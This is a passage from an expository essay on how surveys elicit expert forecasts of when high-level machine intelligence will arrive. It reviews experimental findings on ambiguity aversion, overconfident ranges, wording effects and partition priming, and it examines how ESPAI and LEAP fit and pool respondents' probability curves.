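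A second experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues supports this account. They had 62 students bet on a French stock index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, all about three months ahead. Half the students had a chance of real payment. The researchers found each student's median twice, once from the whole range and once from the range between the quartiles. The two medians agreed well, as they should if each student had one set of probabilities for each source, except for the remote temperature with hypothetical prizes. This case is the most like HLMI, since the subject was unfamiliar and no money was at stake. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and could be chance, given how many tests the researchers ran.

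The other possibility is that the expert has a range of probabilities. Someone who considers anything from 40% to 55% reasonable for HLMI by 2038, and who judges every bet by its worst case, will value the bet on HLMI at 40% and the bet against it at 45%, as our third expert did. The corrected 47.5% is then only the midpoint of the range, and the expert may not believe it more than any other value in the range.

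Ellsberg proposed a less extreme rule that combines the worst case with a best estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more the person trusts it. Suppose the expert's best estimate is 50%, the range is 30% to 60%, and the two parts count equally. The bet on HLMI is then worth (50 + 30)/2, or 40%, and the bet against it is worth (50 + 40)/2, or 45%. These answers are the same as before, but the correction now misses the best estimate by 2.5 points. It would be exact only if the best estimate lay in the middle of the range. The wheel can't reveal the 50%, but asking directly for a best estimate might.

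More choices of this kind won't settle the dispute. Baillon and colleagues show that, in one standard model of people who hold a range of probabilities, the insensitivity index also measures how wide that range is. The expert in the table, for example, might put the chance of HLMI by 2031 anywhere from 17.5% to 47.5%, and give the worst case two-thirds of the weight and the best case one-third. That expert would also have a matching probability of 27.5%. But worst-case thinking alone can't explain sums above 1. Answers of 0.50 and 0.57 would imply a range whose lower limit, 50%, is above its upper limit, 43%.

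A coin toss gives some reason to call the preference a mistake. If our third expert tosses a fair coin to choose between the bet on HLMI and the bet against it, the chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the chance of HLMI. The expert can therefore create a 50% lottery from two bets that each seem worse than a 50% lottery. The expert could reply that the coin doesn't help, because after it lands they still hold a bet with unknown odds. Anscombe and Aumann ruled out this reply by assuming that it doesn't matter which uncertainty is resolved first.

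Savage and Ellsberg both judged an axiom by whether a person wanted to follow it after careful thought. An interviewer can apply that test by showing the expert the two matching probabilities and explaining the coin toss. If the expert then revises the answers so that they sum to 1, the interviewer can use the new ones. If the expert stands by 0.40 and 0.45, a range of 40% to 55% represents those answers more faithfully than the midpoint of 47.5%. A pensions ministry could still use the range by checking whether its plan would differ between the two ends.

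### Whether expertise reduces the effect

General knowledge seems to help only a little. In the Dutch panel, people who knew more about finance were slightly less insensitive (a partial correlation of about −0.10), but their ambiguity aversion was not significantly different. Education made little difference to either. This is a weak test of expertise, because financial knowledge doesn't help people guess the colour of a ball.

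Familiarity with the subject of the bet may matter more. In a study by Abdellaoui and colleagues, students were more willing to bet on unlikely temperatures in Paris than on equally unlikely ones in a remote country when the prizes were real. Dimmock and colleagues found that ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own shares, but only if they considered stock returns highly ambiguous. They link this to the competence hypothesis, which holds that people are more willing to bet on unknown odds in fields they feel they know well.

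If the hypothesis holds for AI researchers, some of them may prefer a bet on their own field to the wheel, which would push their sums above 1. The same researcher might feel competent to judge the next three years of AI but not the 2050s. The reduction in stated probabilities would then grow with the date, making the later quantiles too late but leaving the earlier ones nearly correct. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments asked specialists about their own subject, but an interviewer can check it by running the complement test for an early date and a late one.

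## What experiments show about question format and wording

The corrections for ambiguity aversion assume that an expert's belief stays the same when the interviewer changes the bet. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption with questions about populations, temperatures and patients' prospects, changing only the way they ask. They found that answers depend on whether people give a value or a probability, and on how the question describes the event.

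### Giving a value or giving a probability

In *New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions*, Fujii, Seaver and Edwards (1977) asked 66 students about percentages, such as the share of Californians who lived in Los Angeles County. Some students were given odds and had to name percentages. For example, they named a figure for which the odds were 3 to 1 that the true share was lower (the 75% quantile). Others were given five percentages and had to state the odds that the true share was above or below each one.

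| True values | If calibrated | Students gave percentages | Students gave odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range from the 1% to the 99% quantile | 2% | 33% | 4–6% |
| Between the quartiles | 50% | 35% | 26–32% |

For the students who gave percentages, a third of the true values fell outside a range that should have excluded only 2%. Giving odds nearly removed this error but did not make the middle half of the distribution more accurate. An earlier experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1978) also traced part of the problem to the question format. In that experiment, the middle half contained close to 50% of the true values with either format.

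The students who gave odds may not have had better beliefs. Fujii and colleagues point out that reluctance to give extreme answers could explain both results in the tails. It would keep the 1% and 99% quantiles too close together when people name percentages. It would also stop people from giving odds of 99 to 1, and a true value could land in the extreme tails only if someone had given odds that long against it.

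Asking for the two ends of a range separately also makes the range more likely to contain the true value. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared people who gave a single 80% range with people who gave 10% and 90% quantiles in separate questions. A blog post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern reports that the single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time, and the separate bounds 57%. Soll and Klayman suggested that people who answer two questions draw on more evidence, according to *effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020).

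Soll and Klayman also found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If our first imaginary researcher, whose quartiles for HLMI are 2034 and 2052, placed each quartile only 40% as far from the median, the researcher would state 2037 and 2044. On the researcher's own curve, that period holds only about 20% of the probability.

Expertise may not reduce overconfidence in ranges. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for ranges about both the IT industry and the university. On each topic, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as the novices' ranges did. An AI researcher may have a better median than an outsider and be just as overconfident about the range.

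The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), expects no mathematical fix to work consistently, because the problem is psychological. The experiments support his view, since no fixed factor for stretching the ranges would suit every format, subject and person.

### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, offer an explanation that assumes no bias in how people recall evidence. Suppose someone estimating Burma's population thinks of three other Asian countries and gives their smallest and largest populations as a range that is certain to contain the answer. If Burma is like a fourth random draw from the same group, its population is equally likely to fall below all three, in the lower gap between them,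 in the upper gap, or above all three. The range therefore contains it only half the time. With *n* examples, the chance is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is only 75% with seven.

People avoid most of this error when they judge a range that is given to them. They count how many of the countries they remember fall inside the range, and the share that do is on average close to the true proportion, even in a small sample.

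To test the explanation, Hansson and colleagues asked 20 students to give 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries. Another 20 students judged the chance that each of those ranges contained the true figure. The second group's confidence exceeded the hit rate by only about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the first group's did. When the second group then gave their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

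Winman, Hansson and Juslin built an elicitation method on this result in *Subjective probability intervals* (2004). The interviewer proposes a range, the person gives its probability, and the interviewer widens or narrows the range until that probability reaches the target. A lottery check with a moving date works in much the same way, except that the person compares the range with a wheel instead of stating a number. This is the best experimental reason to expect that a lottery check would help with ranges that are too narrow. The researcher who named 2037 as the lower quartile would give HLMI a 40% chance by that date, prefer a bet on HLMI by then to a 25% wheel, and move the quartile earlier.

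However, the students in Hansson's experiment judged ranges that other people had produced. Hansson and colleagues note that the difference between the formats would disappear if a judge remembered the same countries as the person who produced the range. An expert who names two quartiles from four remembered examples, and then consults the same four, will find that half of them lie between those quartiles. The expert will then be indifferent between betting on the range and betting on a 50% wheel, even though the range is too narrow.

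People may still benefit from judging their own ranges. The Overcoming Bias blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts chose a realistic range and then said how confident they were in it. The 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. This was a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies may have used different experts or harder questions, which could explain some of the difference. An interviewer can reduce the risk that experts reuse the same evidence by first checking years they haven't named and asking for new examples.

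The question format seems to matter less when people answer with a wheel throughout. The advantage mentioned earlier, of fixing the value and varying the probability, was slight, though consistent across accuracy, precision and whether the curve kept rising.

### Dividing the whole range into intervals

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked people to divide 100% probability among intervals that covered every possible answer. In the first experiment, 103 people forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead in three formats. The true temperature fell within 74% of the 90% ranges people stated, and within 74% of the ranges formed from separate 5% and 95% quantiles. It fell within 88% of the 90% ranges that Haran and colleagues calculated from the probabilities people gave the intervals.

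In the second experiment, on temperatures in Washington, DC, only 7 of the 24 people who gave a 90% range (29%) included the true temperature in it, compared with 74% of those who spread probability over intervals. Everyone in an experiment forecast the same city's weather within a few days of each other, so one unusual week could make most of them miss. That may partly explain why the 90% ranges did so much worse in Washington than in the first experiment, but the interval method did better in both.

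Some of its advantage may come from the form itself. The intervals remind people of extreme temperatures, and people may put some probability in each box because the box is there. In the Washington experiment, the width of the final range depended on the intervals offered. Two forms with 10°F intervals produced ranges of almost the same width (about 33°F), although one form covered twice as many degrees. A form with broad date intervals could therefore widen an expert's forecast of HLMI whether or not the original forecast was too narrow.

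### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains how two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. On this theory, people judge descriptions, which the theory calls hypotheses, and each one has some amount of support, *s*, from the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

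If *A* and *B* are the only two possibilities, the two judgements sum to 1. Listing the cases inside a description, or unpacking it, usually increases its support. If *B* consists of the separate cases *B*₁ and *B*₂, then

*s*(*B*) ≤ *s*(*B*₁ or *B*₂) ≤ *s*(*B*₁) + *s*(*B*₂).

Suppose an expert's support for "HLMI by 2039" is 5 and support for "no HLMI by 2039" is also 5. The expert's probability of HLMI by 2039 is then 5/10, or 50%. The interviewer then replaces the alternative with "HLMI from 2040 to 2052, from 2053 to 2090, or later or never". If these three cases together have a support of 7, the probability of HLMI by 2039 falls to 5/12, or 42%, even though the event is the same and the expert has learned nothing about AI.

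Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors and medical students. In one experiment, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for a short list: gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw a longer list that also named three diagnoses, including appendicitis, that "none of the above" had covered on the short list. Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average, while those who saw the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

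Another of their experiments is closer to a question about AI dates, because it divided a single timeline. In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dying during this admission | 14% |
| Surviving the admission but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
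| Surviving for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should have summed to about 100%. Respondents are unlikely to have forgotten the other outcomes, since it is obvious that a man who doesn't live ten years will die sooner. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that naming one period draws attention to it and away from the rest.

The Tel Aviv physicians probably did not take a question about an outcome as a sign that the outcome was likely. If being asked about an outcome inflated its probability, the answers to a two-way question should also sum to more than 100%. But among 149 medical students in Toronto, half gave a patient a 78% chance of surviving the admission and the other half gave the same patient a 21% chance of dying, a total of 99%. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that their colleagues were judging different outcomes.

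When people estimate values instead of probabilities, estimates of a percentage and its complement don't always sum to 100%. Fujii and colleagues asked some students for a percentage and others for its complement. For one question, the medians were 51% and 32%, which leaves 17% of the population in neither group. The combined estimates were consistently too low for 14 of 18 questions among students who gave percentages, but for only 5 among those who gave odds.

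### Answers pulled towards equal shares

People who know little about a set of possibilities often begin by treating them as equally likely, and the wording of a question can determine how many possibilities they see. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked people either for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, or for the probability that the hottest day next week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, and so a starting point of 1/2, while the second suggests seven, and so a starting point of 1/7. Across three questions of this kind, 49% of people gave exactly the probability implied by the longer list (1/7 in the example above) when the wording suggested that list, compared with 19% when it suggested two possibilities.

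The effect persisted when people had a little evidence. People who had read part of a recommendation letter gave a job candidate a median chance of success of 40% under the two-way wording and 23% under the wording that suggested several candidates. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. They confirmed most of the effects on probability judgements, but found them weaker than in 2003.

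Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) shows the same bias when an analyst divides the possibilities into categories and asks for the probability of each. They suspect that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Clemen and Ulu later described judged probability as a weighted average in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. With *n* categories and a weight *w* on equal shares, it can be written as

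judged probability = (1 − *w*) · underlying belief + *w*/*n*.

Suppose our first researcher puts a weight of 0.3 on equal shares. The researcher's probability curve stays the same, but one form uses finer intervals for the years before 2039 and another uses them for the years after it.

| Form with early ranges | Belief | Answer | Form with late ranges | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
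| By 2030 | 10% | 14.5% | By 2039 | 50% | 42.5% |
| 2031–2034 | 15% | 18% | 2040–2052 | 25% | 25% |
| 2035–2039 | 25% | 25% | 2053–2090 | 15% | 18% |
| After 2039 or never | 50% | 42.5% | After 2090 or never | 10% | 14.5% |

The probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2039 is 57.5% on the form with early ranges and 42.5% on the form with late ranges. The implied median moves from 2038 to 2043 solely because the analyst chose different boundaries for the ranges.

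The model also suggests a way to correct the answers. If the interviewer asks yes/no questions about single dates, each answer contains the same pull of 0.3/2, or 15 points. The researcher answers 32.5% for HLMI by 2034 and 50% for HLMI by 2039. Subtracting the first answer from the second cancels the pull and leaves 17.5 points, which is 0.7 times the true 25%. If the interviewer then asks directly about the period from 2035 to 2039, the researcher answers 32.5%, which is 15 points above the difference. This excess equals *w*/2, so *w* must be 0.3, and the interviewer can recover the researcher's curve. Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that a correction based on interior additivity reduces the effect of the categories.

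The diagnoses from Stanford fit this account as well as they fit support theory. Gastroenteritis was one of three categories on the short list and one of six on the long list. Equal shares would be 33% and 17%, and the doctors gave 31% and 16%. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* attributes a similar result about why a car won't start to people spreading probability evenly over categories.

The survival times are harder to explain in this way. If each physician saw a choice between the named outcome and everything else, a total of 164% would require a weight of 0.64 on equal shares of 50%. Every average would then be at least 32%, but the average for dying during the admission was 14%, so attention to the named period probably matters too.

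Both explanations predict problems for questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models probability judgements as small samples combined with a starting assumption, and predicts that people who know less are pulled more strongly towards giving each option an equal probability. Experts have very little direct evidence about when HLMI might arrive, because it would be unprecedented.

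### Lotteries and scoring rules compared with simply asking

In *Belief elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) compared unpaid direct answers with five methods that infer beliefs from paid choices or reports. Participants gave their beliefs about a simple two-player game. The direct answers were as accurate and as additive as those from the paid methods. Correcting for risk aversion made the answers from scoring rules more additive.

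The paid methods better predicted how participants would play. They may have measured the beliefs people act on, rather than the beliefs they report when asked directly. Alternatively, thinking about payments in the belief task may have led participants to approach the game in the same way. For a forecast of HLMI, accuracy matters more than predicting the expert's own bets.

Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) also conclude that theoretically robust but complex methods do not systematically outperform simply asking people for their probabilities. Danz and colleagues' results on the binarized scoring rule suggest one reason. People who saw the exact incentives often misreported even a probability they had been told.

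Trautmann and van de Kuilen did not measure retest consistency, so their results don't show which method would be more likely to give the same answer a month later. Follow-up choices in the Dutch panel showed that lottery choices are far from perfectly stable even within one session. But direct estimates weren't given the same test, so we can't tell whether using a wheel makes answers more repeatable.

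### What a lottery check can detect

A lottery check can catch a number that doesn't match the person's belief. An expert who types 90% instead of 10%, or names the first year that comes to mind, will probably prefer one of the two bets the interviewer offers. The experiments on ranges suggest that the check can also correct quartiles that are too close together, provided the expert thinks of new evidence.

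Wording is different, because the check uses only one description at a time. Suppose a person gives an event a probability of *p*₁ under one description and *p*₂ under another. If the four premises of the lottery method hold, the matching probabilities are

*q*₁ = *p*₁ and *q*₂ = *p*₂, so *q*₁ − *q*₂ = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

The description affects the bet but not the wheel, so its effect doesn't cancel out as the utility function's does. If the Tel Aviv physicians gave their honest judgements, the wheel would have produced the same four averages of 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, even though they sum to 164%.

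A check can seem to detect a wording effect when the bet describes the event differently from the original question. The researcher who filled in the form with early ranges gave HLMI by 2039 a 57.5% chance. A bet on HLMI by 2039 is a yes/no question, for which the weighted-average model gives 50%. The researcher would therefore prefer a 57.5% wheel to the bet, and the interviewer would lower the answer to 50%, the researcher's true belief. On the same form, the researcher gave HLMI by 2030 a 14.5% chance, but the model gives 22% for the yes/no bet, so the check would move the answer further from the researcher's belief of 10%. In both cases, the check replaces the answer to one description with the answer to another, and the researcher's choice doesn't show which is better.

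This argument assumes that wording affects the belief itself. If it affects only the number people report, the effect might disappear when they make a choice with consequences. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head scan for a woman with fever and headache. When the case notes named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% chose the scan. When the notes also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. The students never stated a probability, but their choice was hypothetical.

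Real money doesn't reliably remove the effect either. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) found the pull towards equal shares in a two-hour laboratory market and in a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football that lasted several weeks. They also found signs of it in markets for economic statistics and in horse racing. The racing data covered 6.3 million starts. According to Caltech's *psychology influences markets*, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. However, these bettors were betting at market odds, not choosing between a bet on a horse and a bet on a lottery wheel.

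Fox and Rottenstreich came closest to testing the argument. They offered people a choice between a fixed option and a riskier bet, and changed only the description of the event behind the bet. When the wording suggested two possibilities, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% when it suggested many. This result was barely significant, even with a one-sided test, and Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for it. They calculated that they needed 508 participants to detect an effect of the original size and had 603, so their sample was probably not too small. Wording may affect choices less than it affects stated probabilities.

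No experiment appears to have run a full lottery check under two descriptions of the same event. Researchers could randomly assign experts to the two descriptions, record a probability from each expert, and then use a wheel to find their matching probabilities. If the groups' stated probabilities differ by 15 points and their matching probabilities do too, the check has not reduced the effect of the wording. If the gap shrinks to 5 points, about two-thirds of the original gap came from how people reported their beliefs. Researchers would have to keep each group's description unchanged in the bets, because switching both groups to a common yes/no bet could close the gap even if careful choices had no effect.

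Until someone runs that experiment, an interviewer can give the same expert both descriptions. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For HLMI, the interviewer could first ask only about "by 2039", then list several periods before and after that date and ask again. If the answers differ, the interviewer can ask which possibilities the expert had overlooked the first time, and whether the expert assigned probability to any of them only because it was listed.

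## How surveys and interviews elicit dates for AI milestones

Most published dates for HLMI come from researchers who filled in a form without an interviewer to offer them a bet or a second description. The form usually collects three points on each person's probability curve. Analysts draw the rest of each curve and combine the curves, so their choices also affect the headline date.

### Asking for three years

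At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants voted electronically on the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the results from the organisers and published some of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. A multiple-choice question like this doesn't record how sure people are, so someone who gives "more than 50 years" a 55% chance ticks the same box as someone who is certain of it.

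In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Their definition was less demanding than ESPAI's because a machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical human. They invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses. The largest share, 72, came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, so that respondents would think about what was involved.

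Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, and Müller and Bostrom did not fit a curve to them. For the 90% question, 28 people ticked "never", and the published averages leave them out. Counting those 28 answers as later than any year would move the median to a point that about 60% of the dated answers fall below, so 2075 is probably too early as a summary of everyone who replied.

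Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019) surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They approached people at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete replies. They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and instead asked when AI systems together would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and when a single broadly capable system could do 90% and 99% of them. For each of these five scenarios, respondents gave the years by which they thought it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening.

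This form had no "never" box, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculations. Fifteen people gave at least one such answer, and some explained in a comment box that they meant "never". The researchers also asked for the probabilities of four near-future events, including the arrival of highly automated cars, to assess how well respondents could forecast. Four outcomes are too few to show whether any one person is calibrated.

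### How ESPAI asks

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), conducted in 2016. The team contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey took about 12 minutes. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

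Every round splits its respondents between fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions. For HLMI, the fixed years were 10, 25 and 50 years ahead in 2016 and 10, 20 and 40 years ahead in 2023. The two question types give different dates, so the analysts average them with equal weight.

To keep the survey short, ESPAI doesn't ask everyone about every milestone. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. Another 774 answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also gave dates or probabilities for four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry.

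Grace says the team tested its questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. This can reveal a misleading question before the survey starts, but not the mistakes that the thousands of later respondents make. Those respondents type numbers into text boxes and, as Adamczewski points out, never see the curve that analysts fit to their answers.

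### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP, has fewer people, and each spends more time answering. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on the panel's first three surveys, which 339 experts answered in whole or in part. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. They receive $2,000 for a full year of roughly monthly surveys. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it.

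Most LEAP questions fix a date and ask about a quantity, such as the share of US work hours that will involve help from generative AI in 2030. Experts usually give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The form explains what quantiles are, shows past data and states how the organisers will decide the answer. Experts can type their values or drag points on a chart, and they can change their answers for a short time after the survey. The form is meant to reject quantiles in the wrong order, and the analysts drop any that get through.

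LEAP experts can see and correct their three points on a chart, but not the full curve that analysts fit later. The chart makes a misplaced point easier to notice, but it may also tempt experts to smooth their answers, which is why SRI interviewers hid their charts.

LEAP also scores its quantiles and gives prizes for accuracy. For a stated value *q* of the α quantile and an outcome *x*, the penalty is

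- α(*x* − *q*) if *x* is above *q*
- (1 − α)(*q* − *x*) if *x* is below *q*.

Suppose an expert names 2034 as the 25% quantile of a date and the event happens in 2044. The penalty is 0.25 × 10, or 2.5. If the expert had named 2054, the penalty would have been 0.75 × 10, or 7.5. As *q* moves later, the expected penalty changes at the rate *F*(*q*) − α, so it is lowest at the true quantile. An expert who wants the best average score should therefore answer honestly. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers could instead encourage extreme forecasts. For a question about AGI, nobody can calculate the score until AGI arrives or the deadline passes.

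| Survey | Respondents | Points requested | What respondents saw of their curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Years for 10%, 50% and 90%, or "never" | Nobody fitted a curve |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference attendees | Years for 10%, 50% and 90% | Nothing, as the fitting came later |
| ESPAI, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | 352, 738 and 2,778 authors | Years for 10%, 50% and 90%, or probabilities for three fixed years | Nothing, as the fitting came later |
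| LEAP, from 2025 | 339 experts in the first three surveys | Usually 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles | Their own three points on a chart, which they could move |

### Why lottery checks are missing

No published survey, panel or modelling project on AI milestones appears to have used a lottery check. Individual forecasters may privately compare a bet on their dates with a bet on a wheel or a coin, but the published forecasts don't record it.

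The method is well known outside AI surveys. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review for statisticians, describes the probability wheel. AI surveys rely on written explanations instead. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems will have experiences, explains on its form for fixed-years questions that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. A respondent can read this explanation and still enter a number that doesn't match their belief.

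Structured modelling projects have come closer to an interview. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol called IDEA to elicit how much language models add to the risks it studies. An expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the truth. This last step may reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't involve a gamble. Other projects calculate a date from an explicit model. The median dates from such models listed by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) range from 2052 to after 3000. A lottery check could test an expert's beliefs about the inputs to these models, but not whether the models are right.

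Forecasting tools can also show people the distribution their numbers imply. Adamczewski's MakeDistribution draws a smooth curve through points that a user enters. This helps the user notice an odd shape, but the points may not match the user's beliefs even if the curve looks plausible.

Time is probably the main obstacle. An SRI interview took 30 to 90 minutes for one quantity. At that rate, interviewing the 1,714 people who answered ESPAI's HLMI question in 2023 would have taken about 860 to 2,570 hours, and interviewing the 339 LEAP experts would take about 170 to 510 hours.

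Software could make the bets easier to offer. The earlier worked example needed nine choices to check a median and two quartiles, which at 25 seconds each would take just under four minutes for one milestone. But someone who answered ESPAI's questions about HLMI and four tasks would face 45 choices. Those would take about 19 minutes, and the whole survey now takes about 15. Hurrying people wouldn't help, because time pressure made the students in Rotterdam less sensitive to likelihood. The bets would fit more easily into LEAP, because its experts already spend seven to nine minutes on a typical question.

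Other problems with AI forecasts may also seem more urgent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call the infrastructure for these forecasts immature, partly because so few forecasts have reached their resolution date. They make eight recommendations, including independent tests of influential models and better monitoring of AI capabilities, but none is about how to elicit one person's probabilities.

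### Turning three answers into a curve

ESPAI's analysts fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. Its cumulative distribution is

*F*(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ *x*ᵏ⁻¹ e^(−*x*/θ) d*x*,

where *t* is the number of years from the survey and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve climb to 100%. The number *k* controls the curve's shape, and θ stretches it along the time axis. Two answers are enough to fix both numbers, so the third answer will lie on the curve only by luck.

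Our first researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance by the end of 2030, 50% by 2039 and 90% by 2090. Counting from the end of 2026, these points are 4, 13 and 64 years away. The only gamma curve through the first two points has *k* of about 1.9 and θ of about 8. It reaches 90% in 2057, 33 years before the researcher's date.

ESPAI's analysts instead choose the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̂ᵢ*)². Here *pᵢ* is the respondent's probability at each point and *p̂ᵢ* is the curve's. Adamczewski objects that this treats a difference of 5 percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. Near 99%, it can turn a small chance that the event happens later into almost none. Adamczewski's alternative is the log loss,

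−Σ[*pᵢ* log *p̂ᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *p̂ᵢ*)],

which penalises such errors much more. The table gives approximate results for our researcher.

| By the end of | Researcher's answer | Gamma through the first two points | Gamma, least squares | Gamma, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 2039 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 41% |
| 2090 | 90% | 99.7% | 97% | 92% |

Fitting by least squares lowers the probability that HLMI arrives after 2090, or never arrives, from the researcher's 10% to 3%. Using log loss restores most of that probability but puts the median four or five years later than the researcher said. No gamma curve fits all three answers, so a better loss function can only distribute the error differently.

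Adamczewski found the same conflict in the 2023 data. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases, least squares matched two of the three points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it more than 99.9%, which multiplied the respondent's odds by 777. The log loss avoided these extreme errors.

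Adamczewski then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through every point the respondent gave, but the values between those points are still guesses. If our researcher had given only the three answers in the table, a straight line between the last two would imply a 60% chance by 2052, while the researcher actually believes the chance is 75%.

Using the log loss, the flexible curves or other standard distributions hardly changed the group forecast. Most of the original fits were good enough, which may explain this, though Adamczewski does not fully understand the result. The choice of curve therefore matters most to someone using one expert's forecast, especially its tails.

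LEAP's analysts face a similar problem because they fit a two-parameter gamma or beta distribution to three quantiles. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile, where experts gave no answers.

### Combining many curves into one

ESPAI's group forecast is the mean of the individual probability curves, calculated separately for each year. Using the median instead can give a very different result. Suppose three experts give these probabilities for HLMI.

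| By the end of | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 5% | 1% | 22% | 5% |
| 2050 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2080 | 99% | 90% | 30% | 73% | 90% |

Both group curves reach 50% in 2050. But the mean gives HLMI a 22% chance by 2035, because one expert thinks it is likely by then, while the median gives it only 5%. By 2080 the median has reached 90%, but the third expert's doubts keep the mean at 73%. The median curve looks more confident in such cases because it doesn't depend on how far the other two experts' estimates are from the middle one. A ministry that wants to prepare for an early arrival would plan quite differently depending on which curve it used.

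Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone examined in the 2023 data. These are the resulting dates, including those from the earlier method:

| 2023 answers | Curves and pooling | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The time between a 20% and an 80% probability is 79 years for HLMI, 792 years for FAOL and 55 years for the combined forecast. The last row differs from the others in mixing the two questions as well as in pooling. Respondents disagreed widely despite the narrow combined range. For 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ran from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many answers were close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so few people gave an answer near the mean.

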